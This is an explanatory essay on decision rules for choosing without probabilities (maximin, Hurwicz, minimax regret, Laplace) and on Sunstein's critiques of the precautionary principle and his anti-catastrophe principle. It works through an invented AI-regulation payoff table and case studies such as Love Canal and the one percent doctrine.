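# Maximin and anti-catastrophe principles for regulating AI when probabilities are unknown

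## Risk, uncertainty and rules for choosing without probabilities

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser cannot say how likely their outcomes are. A person who follows it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule bears on what a government should do about a technology that might cause a catastrophe when nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. Governments have faced this question with nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

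In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) accepts that probabilities are sometimes unknown and that eliminating the worst case is then a tempting response. He finds serious problems with this response when the precaution is costly or risky in itself, removes large benefits, or creates new uncertain risks. Sunstein had earlier proposed a narrower idea, the anti-catastrophe principle, under which governments have good reason to take special precautions against catastrophic risks to which they cannot assign probabilities.

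### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The debate draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) argued that businesses make profits because of uncertainty that no one can insure against.

Knight used the word "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured. The chance of a six on a perfect die follows from arithmetic, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Arithmetic cannot give the chance that a building will burn down, but an insurer can estimate it by counting past fires among similar buildings. A champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting can treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to customers.

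Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with other cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can calculate some of the factors, but neither calculation nor a table of past cases gives the probability that the final judgement is wrong. The manufacturer will still form an estimate, and then a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Knight agreed that this confidence has the form of a probability, a fraction between zero and one, but denied that it measures anything objective.

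Knight also described an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that it holds both colours, while another knows it holds three red balls for every black one. If the first man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were even, although he has no evidence that they are.

Knight also wrote that for someone facing a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, which complicates how later writers use his distinction. A known probability is useful mainly because people can group many cases and let the gains and losses cancel out. He thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as wholly isolated, except when they stake their whole fortune or their life on it. A catastrophe for an entire society looks like that exception, since no insurer can spread the loss across other societies. Knight drew the distinction to explain profit,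 and he offered no special rule for such decisions.

John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The most uncertain were whether there would be a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and when a new invention would become obsolete. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made a proper "Benthamite calculation", multiplying each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and summing the results. Keynes thought this was a pretence, and accused the economics of his day of it too.

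Bounded uncertainty lies between risk and Knightian uncertainty. The regulator knows that a probability falls within a range, say 1% to 10%, but knows nothing about where in the range it falls. A range of 1% to 2% is close to ordinary risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to Knightian uncertainty.

Ignorance is a deeper condition than Knightian uncertainty because the chooser cannot even list the possible outcomes, and every rule for choosing without probabilities needs at least that list. Knight briefly allowed for ignorance when he mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Decision theorists, however, commonly use "ignorance" where the chooser lacks only the probabilities, as Johan Gustafsson (2022) does in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. Sunstein and other writers on regulation call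 that condition Knightian uncertainty. An AI regulator faces it when they can describe an accident, a deliberate misuse and a loss of human control but cannot assign a probability to any of them.

### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard method when probabilities are available. An agency lists the effects of each option, including doing nothing, and puts a money value on each effect. It multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected value. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion counts as a loss of $100 million, so a regulation that removes that chance is worth adopting if it costs $60 million but not if it costs $200 million. If the agency doesn't know the probability, it can't calculate the expected value.

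The precautionary principle applies to possible harms that nobody has yet proved. Its weak form does little more than remove an excuse for delay. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. An agency must still judge whether the threat is serious and whether the measure is cost-effective, and a government that weighs the costs and then declines to act has not broken the principle.

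Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature (1982), activities "should not proceed" while people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further, calling for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and for the proponent of an activity, not the public, to bear the burden of proof. On that approach, an AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it. Sunstein quotes both documents in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and rejects the strong form as paralysing, because inaction and regulation both create risks.

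Neither form ranks several options against each other. A regulator who wants a ranking, and has no probabilities, needs a decision rule.

### Five rules applied to one invented case

Luce and Raiffa (1957) state the general problem in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*. Someone must choose one act from a set, and how good each act turns out to be depends on which "state of nature" holds. Suppose a regulator can permit a powerful new AI system, require testing before release, or ban it. The system may prove benign, flawed but fixable, or catastrophic. The figures in this table are invented and stand for net benefit to society in arbitrary units.

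| Invented payoffs | AI benign | AI flawed but fixable | AI catastrophic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 100 | 40 | −1000 |
| Test first | 90 | 60 | −150 |
| Ban | −10 | −10 | −50 |

Testing delays the benefits slightly, catches some of the fixable faults, and reduces but does not eliminate the damage in the catastrophic state. The ban gives up the benefits and costs something to enforce. It still leaves a loss of 50 in the catastrophic state, assuming someone abroad builds a similar system.

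Under maximin the regulator compares the worst entries in the three rows, −1000, −150 and −50, and bans the system because −50 is the least bad. John von Neumann first proposed the rule for games against an intelligent opponent, who can be expected to do the player as much harm as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald extended it to choices where the outcome depends on nature, which has no such aim.

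Maximax is the opposite rule. The regulator compares the best entries, 100, 90 and −10, and permits the system.

The Hurwicz rule lies between these extremes. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed it in 1951. The chooser picks a number *a* between 0 and 1 to express caution, and scores each option as

*a* × (worst outcome) + (1 − *a*) × (best outcome).

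With *a* at 1 the rule becomes maximin, and with *a* at 0 it becomes maximax. The scores are 100 − 1100*a* for permission, 90 − 240*a* for testing and −10 − 40*a* for the ban. The regulator therefore permits if *a* is below about 1.2%, bans if it is above 50%, and tests if it is in between. Because *a* expresses an attitude and is not an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, it is awkward for a regulator to defend one value over another.

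Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, compares each result with the best that the regulator could have done in the same state. If the AI proves benign, the best available result is 100, so a regulator who banned it has a regret of 110. The full set is:

| Regret | AI benign | AI flawed but fixable | AI catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 0 | 20 | 950 | 950 |
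| Test first | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban | 110 | 70 | 0 | 110 |

The regulator chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is to test first. A slightly higher loss would change this decision. If a catastrophe after testing caused a loss of 165 instead of 150, the maximum regret from testing would rise to 115 and the regulator would ban the system.

The last of the five is the equal-probability rule, also called the Laplace rule or the principle of insufficient reason. The regulator treats each state as equally likely, as Knight's first man does when he bets on the urn, and chooses the option with the highest average. Permission averages about −287, testing 0 and the ban about −23, so the regulator again tests first.

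Regulators who agree on every figure in the table could therefore permit the technology, test it or ban it, depending on which rule they use.

Knowing the probabilities would remove that freedom. Suppose the regulator knew that the AI had a 90% chance of being benign, with the remaining 10% split between the catastrophic and fixable states. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5%, permission would have an expected value of 88.8 and testing about 86. If it were 1%, testing would have the higher expected value, 84.9 against 83.6. The break-even probability, at which the two options have equal expected value, is about 0.8%.

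Even a range of probabilities may be enough to choose by expected value. If the regulator knew only that the chance of catastrophe was between 2% and 10%, testing would have the highest expected value throughout that range, however the remaining probability was divided between the other two states. The ban would have a higher expected value than testing only if the chance of catastrophe was above 41%. Maximin ignores probabilities, which is why its defenders usually confine it to cases where the regulator can't estimate even a range.

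### Why theory has not settled on a rule

Mathematicians and economists have tried to choose between the rules by asking which satisfy reasonable-looking conditions. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early example. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) examines how someone should choose with no information that singles out any state, and without even a fixed list of states.

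Their approach leads to a surprisingly narrow class of rules. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives a simplified proof, which can be illustrated with numbers from the invented table. It assumes that the regulator does not care which state carries which payoff, or whether a state is divided in two. An option that pays 90 in one state and −150 in another must then rank equally with its mirror image, which pays −150 and 90. If the second state is divided in two, the first option becomes (90, −150, −150) and the mirror image becomes (−150, 90, 90), and the two must still rank equally. An option with one good state in three is therefore worth the same as one with two good states.

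Any other option with a best payoff of 90 and a worst of −150 is at least as good as one of these and no better than the other, so it must rank level with both. Only the best and worst payoffs can therefore affect the choice, as is the case under maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule. The M-Phi post is sympathetic to the Hurwicz rule but now finds it too restrictive. Under that rule, a testing regime that turned the fixable state into a loss of 100 would score the same as one that turned it into a gain of 60.

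Gustafsson shows that the trouble is general. He takes five conditions, each of them plausible:

- Adding a further option does not change how two existing options compare.
- If two options differ only in that two states, neither more probable than the other, have swapped payoffs, the options rank level.
- Splitting a state into two duplicates changes nothing.
- An option that is at least as good in every state and better in one is the better option.
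- If a first option is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

No rule can satisfy all five. Every rule in the invented case fails somewhere, and the failures are not exotic.

The equal-probability rule violates the condition about splitting. If the regulator divides "AI catastrophic" into "catastrophic accident" and "catastrophic misuse", with the same payoffs in each, there are four states, and testing averages −37.5 against −30 for the ban. The regulator then switches from testing to a ban only because the list of states is more detailed. Critics have long treated this as a decisive objection to the rule. Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because it applies to any rule that meets the other four conditions.

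Maximin violates the fourth condition. A ban with an exemption for medical research might be worth 5 in the benign and fixable states and −50 in the catastrophic one. It would do better than the plain ban in the first two states and equally well in the third, but maximin ranks the two bans equally because their worst outcomes are the same.

Minimax regret breaks the fourth condition too, and it also breaks the first. If the regulator adds a worldwide moratorium to the table, with payoffs of −60, −60 and −30, the rule would not select it, because its largest regret is 160. But the moratorium raises the best available payoff in the catastrophic state from −50 to −30, which raises testing's largest regret to 120. The ban's largest regret stays at 110, so the regulator now bans the system instead of testing it. A lobbyist who wanted the ban could therefore get it by putting the moratorium on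 the agenda.

Maximin is compatible with results like these, but so are other rules. A regulator who adopts maximin needs reasons from the case at hand, for example that one option's worst outcome is far worse than the alternative's and that avoiding it would mean giving up little.

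## Sunstein's case against worst-case thinking

Sunstein doubts that people who focus on the worst outcome usually have good reasons for doing so. Since 1999 he has argued, sometimes with co-authors, that fear of a vivid disaster can spread on very little evidence and that frightened people stop asking how likely the disaster is. The precautions they demand may then create new dangers. He does not want governments to ignore disasters either, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (Sunstein 2007) he treats panic and neglect as opposite errors.

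### How a fear spreads

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It saves time, but it makes one recent plane crash count for more than years of safe flights. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) asked why millions of people make the same mistake at once. They attributed it to availability cascades, in which repeating a belief in public makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

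The process is partly informational. A few residents say that a waste dump is making children ill. Neighbours who know nothing about toxicology take this as evidence and start to believe it. The next person then hears the claim from more people, although nobody has added any evidence. People with good information of their own may remain unconvinced, but most of a community can come to share a belief based on almost no evidence.

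The other part is reputational. People who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem callous. Newcomers to the discussion therefore hear mostly alarm, and anyone who still dissents faces growing pressure to explain why.

It is often sensible to learn from other people and to care what they think, so neither part requires anyone to be foolish. Some cascades also do good by drawing attention to a problem the public had ignored. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the struggle for black civil rights in the United States. They use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade to advance an agenda, selfish or not. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise enormous damages awards, and environmental groups publicise disasters.

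Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local board of education for one dollar. The site became a school and a playground, with more than 200 houses around it. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978, but said the levels were not threatening and the water was safe to drink.

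That June the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby. She organised protests door to door, and later led the homeowners' association and appeared on national television. The local health department cited controlled studies that had found no evidence of leukaemia, but it did not explain the figures, which reassured nobody. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. Residents asked how the place could be too dangerous for a baby and safe for everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency.

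Within days of Carter's declaration, scientists who had re-examined the evidence were suggesting that the danger was exaggerated, but the fear grew. In early 1979 Congress heard of very high rates of miscarriage and nervous breakdown in the area. Those findings were discredited two years later, but anyone who questioned them at the time risked being accused of joining a cover-up. A study for the Justice Department then reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had checked it, and in May 1980 the *New York Times* put it on the front page. The same month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

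In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from the evacuated area and elsewhere, and found no evidence of contamination at Love Canal. State health researchers found no abnormal trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the site ever posed a significant risk, and that the government could have saved many more lives by spending the same money on other dangers, such as poor diet.

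Both mechanisms are easy to see in this story, but calling the response an overreaction depends on studies that did not exist in 1978. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) admit a similar difficulty about the American anthrax scare of 2001. It is hard to tell from a single case whether a precaution was excessive or harm was avoided by luck, so they base their claim of overreaction on a pattern across dozens of cases. A cascade also explains only how a belief spread, so the belief may still be true, whether it concerns chemical waste or AI.

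As remedies, Kuran and Sunstein propose a scientific database open to anyone, and government structures that would shield civil servants from sudden public demands. They also defend peer review and cost-benefit analysis as checks on agencies and legislators.

### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes an error in which people with strong feelings about an outcome pay little attention to its probability. This differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to misjudge the probability.

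His simplest evidence is an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked some participants to imagine a study that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one that might cost them $20. Each participant named the most they would pay to avoid taking part. For the $20 penalty, the median was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance, roughly in line with expected value. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

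Sunstein then tried a more realistic question. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, with seven possible answers from $0 to "$800 or more". He randomly assigned the students to four groups. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or described it as gruesome, intensely painful and eating away at the internal organs. He expected the tenfold difference in risk to matter less to students who read the vivid description. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard Law School students in 2008. The table gives each group's mean answer, with the median in brackets.

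| Cancer risk eliminated | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) | $59 ($25) | $212 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, the larger risk raised the mean offer by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The result was clearer at Harvard, where students given the plain description offered about four times as much to remove the larger risk as the smaller one, while those given the vivid description offered almost the same for both. With the vivid description, the median offer was higher for the smaller risk, but not significantly so.

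Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked the Harvard class how much money they would demand to accept a real electric shock. Students faced either a certain shock or a 1% chance of one, either right after class or a year later. The median demand was $100 among students who faced a certain shock a year later and $50 in the other three groups. They found no significant difference between the amounts demanded for a 1% chance and for certainty. The data also did not support their expectation that a year of waiting would add anxiety and raise the price.

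The shock result is weaker evidence than it looks. The groups had between 12 and 23 members, and a few enormous demands pulled the averages up, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The mean demand for a certain shock was about twice the mean for a 1% chance. Still, a hundredfold difference in risk should have produced a far bigger gap, and the experiments consistently show this shortfall.

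Fear is only part of the explanation, because most people also have no feel for very small probabilities, particularly when they see only one. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. This insensitivity can lead people to do too little as well as too much. A person may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed.

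The participants in all these experiments knew the probability, so anyone who disregarded it was throwing away information. A regulator who has no probability is in a different position. In a footnote, Sunstein allows that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to follow maximin and focus on the worst case. He later built the anti-catastrophe principle on that exception.

### The paralysis argument

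In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein interprets the strong precautionary principle as requiring regulation of any risk that meets a minimal standard of scientific plausibility, even at a high cost. He objects that the costs and side effects of regulation meet that standard too. This objection doesn't depend on people being afraid.

Some regulation causes harm by taking benefits away. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but other patients go without a treatment that would have helped them. Precautions can also create or increase other dangers, called substitute risks. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. After the crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996, the American government tightened airport security against terrorism, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the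 new measures may have caused deaths, because they made flying slower and more expensive and so encouraged people to drive, which is much more dangerous.

Expensive regulation may itself be dangerous, because people with less money tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites an estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, though other researchers dispute it. He applies this reasoning to the limit on arsenic in drinking water. Reducing the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year, and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. By the estimate, spending $200 million would cause about 28 deaths. A regulator who considers the worst case under the old limit has to tighten it, but one who considers the worst case under the new limit, in which 28 people die to save five, has to keep the old one. Sunstein does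 not endorse the estimate. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe it, because a plausible danger is enough to trigger the strong principle.

Many people nevertheless think the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the illnesses it would have cured. They tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. Some hazards come to mind more easily than others, and strong feelings lead people to neglect probability. People also overlook a regulation's indirect effects, for example when a costly arsenic standard closes a small water company and its customers turn to private wells with even more arsenic.

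Supporters can repair the principle by weighing the risks on both sides. Sunstein does not object to this, but he thinks it makes the principle look more and more like cost-benefit analysis.

Maximin does not cause paralysis, because it always permits at least one option. But people can still misapply it by considering only some of the risks. In the invented case of the AI regulator, maximin favoured the ban because its worst outcome was a loss of only 50. If the ban could also lead to a loss of 200, perhaps because nobody developed a badly needed medical treatment, maximin would favour testing instead.

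Sunstein made two further objections to maximin in 2003. An agency that follows maximin will spend too much on the hazards it understands least, because the less it knows about a hazard, the worse the outcome it has to assume. Research also turns some unknown probabilities into known ones, so an agency may do better to study a hazard than to act on the worst case, especially if acting creates dangers of its own.

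### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind reported the best-known official statement of worst-case thinking in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron retells the episode in his London Review of Books review of *Worst-Case Scenarios*. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Osama bin Laden had met a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission shortly before the 11 September attacks. When Cheney's advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered to help al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1% chance, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

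In *Terrible Ifs*, the political scientist Benjamin Friedman shows how worst-case thinking leads to overspending. Removing a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is worth at most $100, but someone who treats the loss as certain will pay up to $10,000, a hundred times too much.

Sunstein's main objection is that the doctrine ignores the cost of the response and the substitute risks it creates. City Journal's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* gives one of his examples. A cargo ship might be carrying a nuclear weapon, so a government that took the doctrine literally would close the country's borders. Closing them could kill thousands of people by making the world poorer. The paralysis argument also applies here, because if the response has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the government must treat that catastrophe as certain too.

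Sunstein argues that governments should consider both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. He points out that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200 deaths, since both have an expected toll of 100 deaths. A small probability can therefore justify a large effort, but the government still has to ask what the effort will cost and whether it will work.

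The Iraq War is the standard example of a response that went wrong in this way. Sunstein warns in the book that a long war meant to prevent another 11 September could inflame opinion and create more terrorists. Waldron applies the point to Iraq. He writes that the United States and its allies caused tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and a civil war by acting on the chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The occupation also tied down American forces, leaving them unable to respond to threats elsewhere. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call the reaction to 11 September arguably the most severe recent overreaction to a threat. They estimate that the Iraq War cost orders of magnitude more than the attacks, but accept that fear was only one of the war's causes.

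The Iraq war is a better example of substitute risk than of the folly of acting on a 1% chance. Waldron notes that few of the officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in five, or one in three. At those odds the threat deserved serious attention under any method, and the worse mistake was to count so little of the harm and expense the war would bring.

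### Biased analysts and unequal losses

In *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle* (2010), the philosopher Steve Clarke uses Sunstein's own psychological claims to criticize *Laws of Fear*, the 2005 book in which Sunstein restated the paralysis argument. Clarke argues that if bias makes people overlook some risks, they can apply the precautionary principle without paralysis, because they never notice the conflict. The same bias would also distort cost-benefit analysis, since an analyst who overlooks a substitute risk will leave it out of the calculation. To show that cost-benefit analysis is better, Sunstein would have to compare the policies that biased people actually produce when using each method. Clarke finds no such comparison in the book.

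The best reply is to look for evidence that careful analysis reduces bias, and Clarke himself thinks such an argument could succeed. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* already contained some of this evidence. It describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on nuclear waste, which outrages people, and radon gas in homes, which does not. The outrage raised people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk would have. When the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, the effect of outrage fell to that of a 2,000-fold increase, so the information helped, but most people's sense of the threat was still far from the figures.

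Agencies may do better than individuals. In 1989 an American environmental group estimated that one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples, would get cancer. The EPA estimated one in 111,000 and later revised this to one in 250,000. If the revised figure is right, the EPA had first overestimated the risk by a factor of about two, and the environmental group by a factor of about sixty. Cost-benefit analysis also produces a written list of effects and numbers, so an outsider can see what the analyst missed. Zeckhauser and Sunstein want the White House office that reviews federal regulations to do this checking. But Alar is a single case, which Kuran and Sunstein chose to illustrate a needless scare, and nobody in this exchange has made the comparison that Clarke asked for.

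Another argument for precaution is that officials tend to be short-sighted and too optimistic, and a cautious rule might correct these biases. Sunstein accepts that this sometimes works. But he replies that health and the environment are often at stake on both sides, as in the choice between nuclear power and coal, and that nobody can then say which way a cautious rule should lean.

Waldron's review calls Sunstein's treatment of who bears the harm "perfunctory, or, at best, sporadic". He objects especially to valuing a risk by what people would pay to avoid it. Someone who would pay $100,000 to escape a 10% chance of death in effect values their life at $1 million. A poor person can't pay $100,000, so the method gives their life a lower value, and a government that relies on it will find that protecting poor people is seldom worth the money. Waldron also objects that Sunstein defends the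 American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change with a calculation that counts only American costs and benefits, although most of the harm would fall on other countries.

Sunstein can answer part of this. He acknowledges in the book that counting only American interests may be morally wrong, and that Americans may owe poorer countries help because their emissions have done harm. In 2003 he had also argued that precaution often hurts the poor. European limits on aflatoxin, a natural poison that causes liver cancer, would prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where the disease kills 33,000 people a year. World Bank economists expected the same limits to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%. A ban on the insecticide DDT makes sense in rich countries, but in some poor ones DDT is the cheapest effective protection against malaria.

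These cases show that the precautionary principle is an unreliable way to help poor people. They don't justify using willingness to pay to measure what a life is worth, so Waldron's objection to that measure stands. Maximin has a similar problem if the regulator applies it to society-wide totals, because a loss of 50 counts the same whether everyone shares it or it falls entirely on people who had nothing to gain.

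## Sunstein's case for a limited maximin rule

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein attacks the precautionary principle and proposes replacing it with a narrow anti-catastrophe principle for the most serious risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits. He adds "libertarian paternalism", his term for policies that steer people towards choices that improve their lives while leaving them free to choose otherwise. He returned to the anti-catastrophe principle several times over the next two decades, and by 2024 he was asking whether the reasoning behind it covered AI.

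### From global warming to AI

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, the chapter of *Laws of Fear* that introduces the anti-catastrophe principle, Sunstein (2005) writes that regulators who face catastrophic risks of unknown probability "might well do best to follow maximin". His example is global warming. If governments should take aggressive measures against it, he argues, this is partly because the worst outcomes could be catastrophic and scientists cannot yet say how likely they are. The chapter also proposes special rules for irreversible harms, and margins of safety for some risks that fall short of catastrophe.

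Sunstein saw no contradiction between his paralysis argument and the anti-catastrophe principle. He remarked that nobody doubts it makes sense to take precautions. He aimed that argument at the strong precautionary principle, which covers far more risks than the anti-catastrophe principle. A regulator may still find catastrophic risks on both sides of some decisions, but not all.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on the book, finds merit in Sunstein's critique of precaution but calls his own proposals deficient, partly because they leave problems with cost-benefit analysis unsolved.

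A year after the book, Sunstein (2006) restated the idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* as the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle and gave three reasons for it. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A one in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths has an expected toll of 10,000, but few people would react to it as they would to 10,000 certain deaths. Second, politicians put off precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. The third reason is the difference between risk and uncertainty.

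Only the last of these involves unknown probabilities. An agency that knows the odds can correct for public indifference by doing the arithmetic correctly, and for political delay by valuing future benefits properly, without using maximin. The 2006 principle is broader than the 2005 one because it also covers catastrophes whose probability is known but which people ignore. Sunstein illustrated it mainly with global warming, and also discussed genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism. He paired it with a separate principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators pay to keep their options open.

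His next statement was much harsher. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. American regulators have never formally adopted it, but he thought they might be drawn to it when they could not carry out an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change or a new technology. He then listed four conditions under which the rule is attractive:

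- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that it may still be worth eliminating them in terms of expected value.
- The probabilities have a "fat tail", by which he means that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty and can't assign probabilities at all.

Maximin is needed in fewer of the situations on this list than it first appears. When the worst cases are fairly likely, or unlikely but enormous, conventional cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating them. A regulator who knows how fat the tail is can usually calculate an expected value too. Maximin could therefore add something to cost-benefit analysis only under Knightian uncertainty, alone or combined with a suspected fat tail. Even then, Sunstein sees difficulties if eliminating the danger would be very expensive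 or would give up very large gains, including the small or unknown chance of what he calls "miracles".

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Sunstein again wrote more favourably about maximin. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

Sunstein takes up AI in his 2024 essay *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, alongside climate change, pandemics and other hazards. He notes that some people think AI creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction, and asks how to respond if they are correct. He acknowledges that the essay draws on his earlier work, including the 2020 article. The essay is tentative, and he describes its closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

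Sunstein's position changed mainly in emphasis across these publications. In 2002 he allowed that maximin might suit people who can't assign probabilities, but by 2003 he was already complaining that agencies following it would overspend on the hazards they understood least. He already called the anti-catastrophe principle narrow in 2005, and the article that calls maximin terrible still makes an exception for Knightian uncertainty. He did come to require more before making that exception. In 2005 he called maximin appealing "whenever uncertainty is present", though especially for extremely bad outcomes. By 2024 he also wanted to know what the regulator would lose by following it.

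### Rawls's three conditions

The 2024 argument starts from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. In this imagined situation, which he called the original position, people know that some of them may be poor but cannot work out their own chances. Rawls argued that they would reason by maximin and so would allow inequalities only if these benefited the least well-off.

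Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices. He called it an unusual rule and "a rule of thumb", and named three features of a situation that make it plausible:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept".

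He thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were present to the highest degree. The case is weaker if any one is missing. Someone who knows the odds can weight each outcome by its probability, and someone who badly wants the extra gains may reasonably gamble. If the worst outcome is tolerable, there is little reason to give up anything to avoid it.

Sunstein compares a situation with all three features to a "negative freeroll", a bet in which a player can lose but cannot win anything worth having. Nobody has a reason to take that bet, so a player can decline it without estimating the odds.

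Rawls could ensure that the conditions for maximin held because he designed the original position and said he had defined it so that the rule applied, but a regulator has to find out whether they hold for an actual technology.

### Being shot or slapped on the wrist

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to regulation and gave an example with two options. Option A results in either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B results in either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. A person following maximin chooses B because being shot is much worse than a slap, and most people would agree with that choice.

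Sunstein points out that probabilities could change the answer. Suppose A had a 99.99999% chance of paying $100 and a one in ten million chance of getting the chooser shot, while B had a 99.99999% chance of bringing the slap and no money. A might then be the better choice, so Gardiner's example is persuasive only while the odds are unknown.

The case for B also depends on the prizes. A person who chooses B gives up at most $100, which hardly matters compared with the danger of being shot. If option A offered enough money for an operation to save the chooser's child, the case for B would be much weaker, even though the worst outcomes and the lack of probabilities would be the same. In Rawls's terms, the chooser would care a great deal about the gains above the minimum.

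Gardiner based his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle on Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. It recommends precautions against the worst case when all three hold. He added that the threat must be realistic, so that a regulator doesn't have to guard against every imaginable threat.

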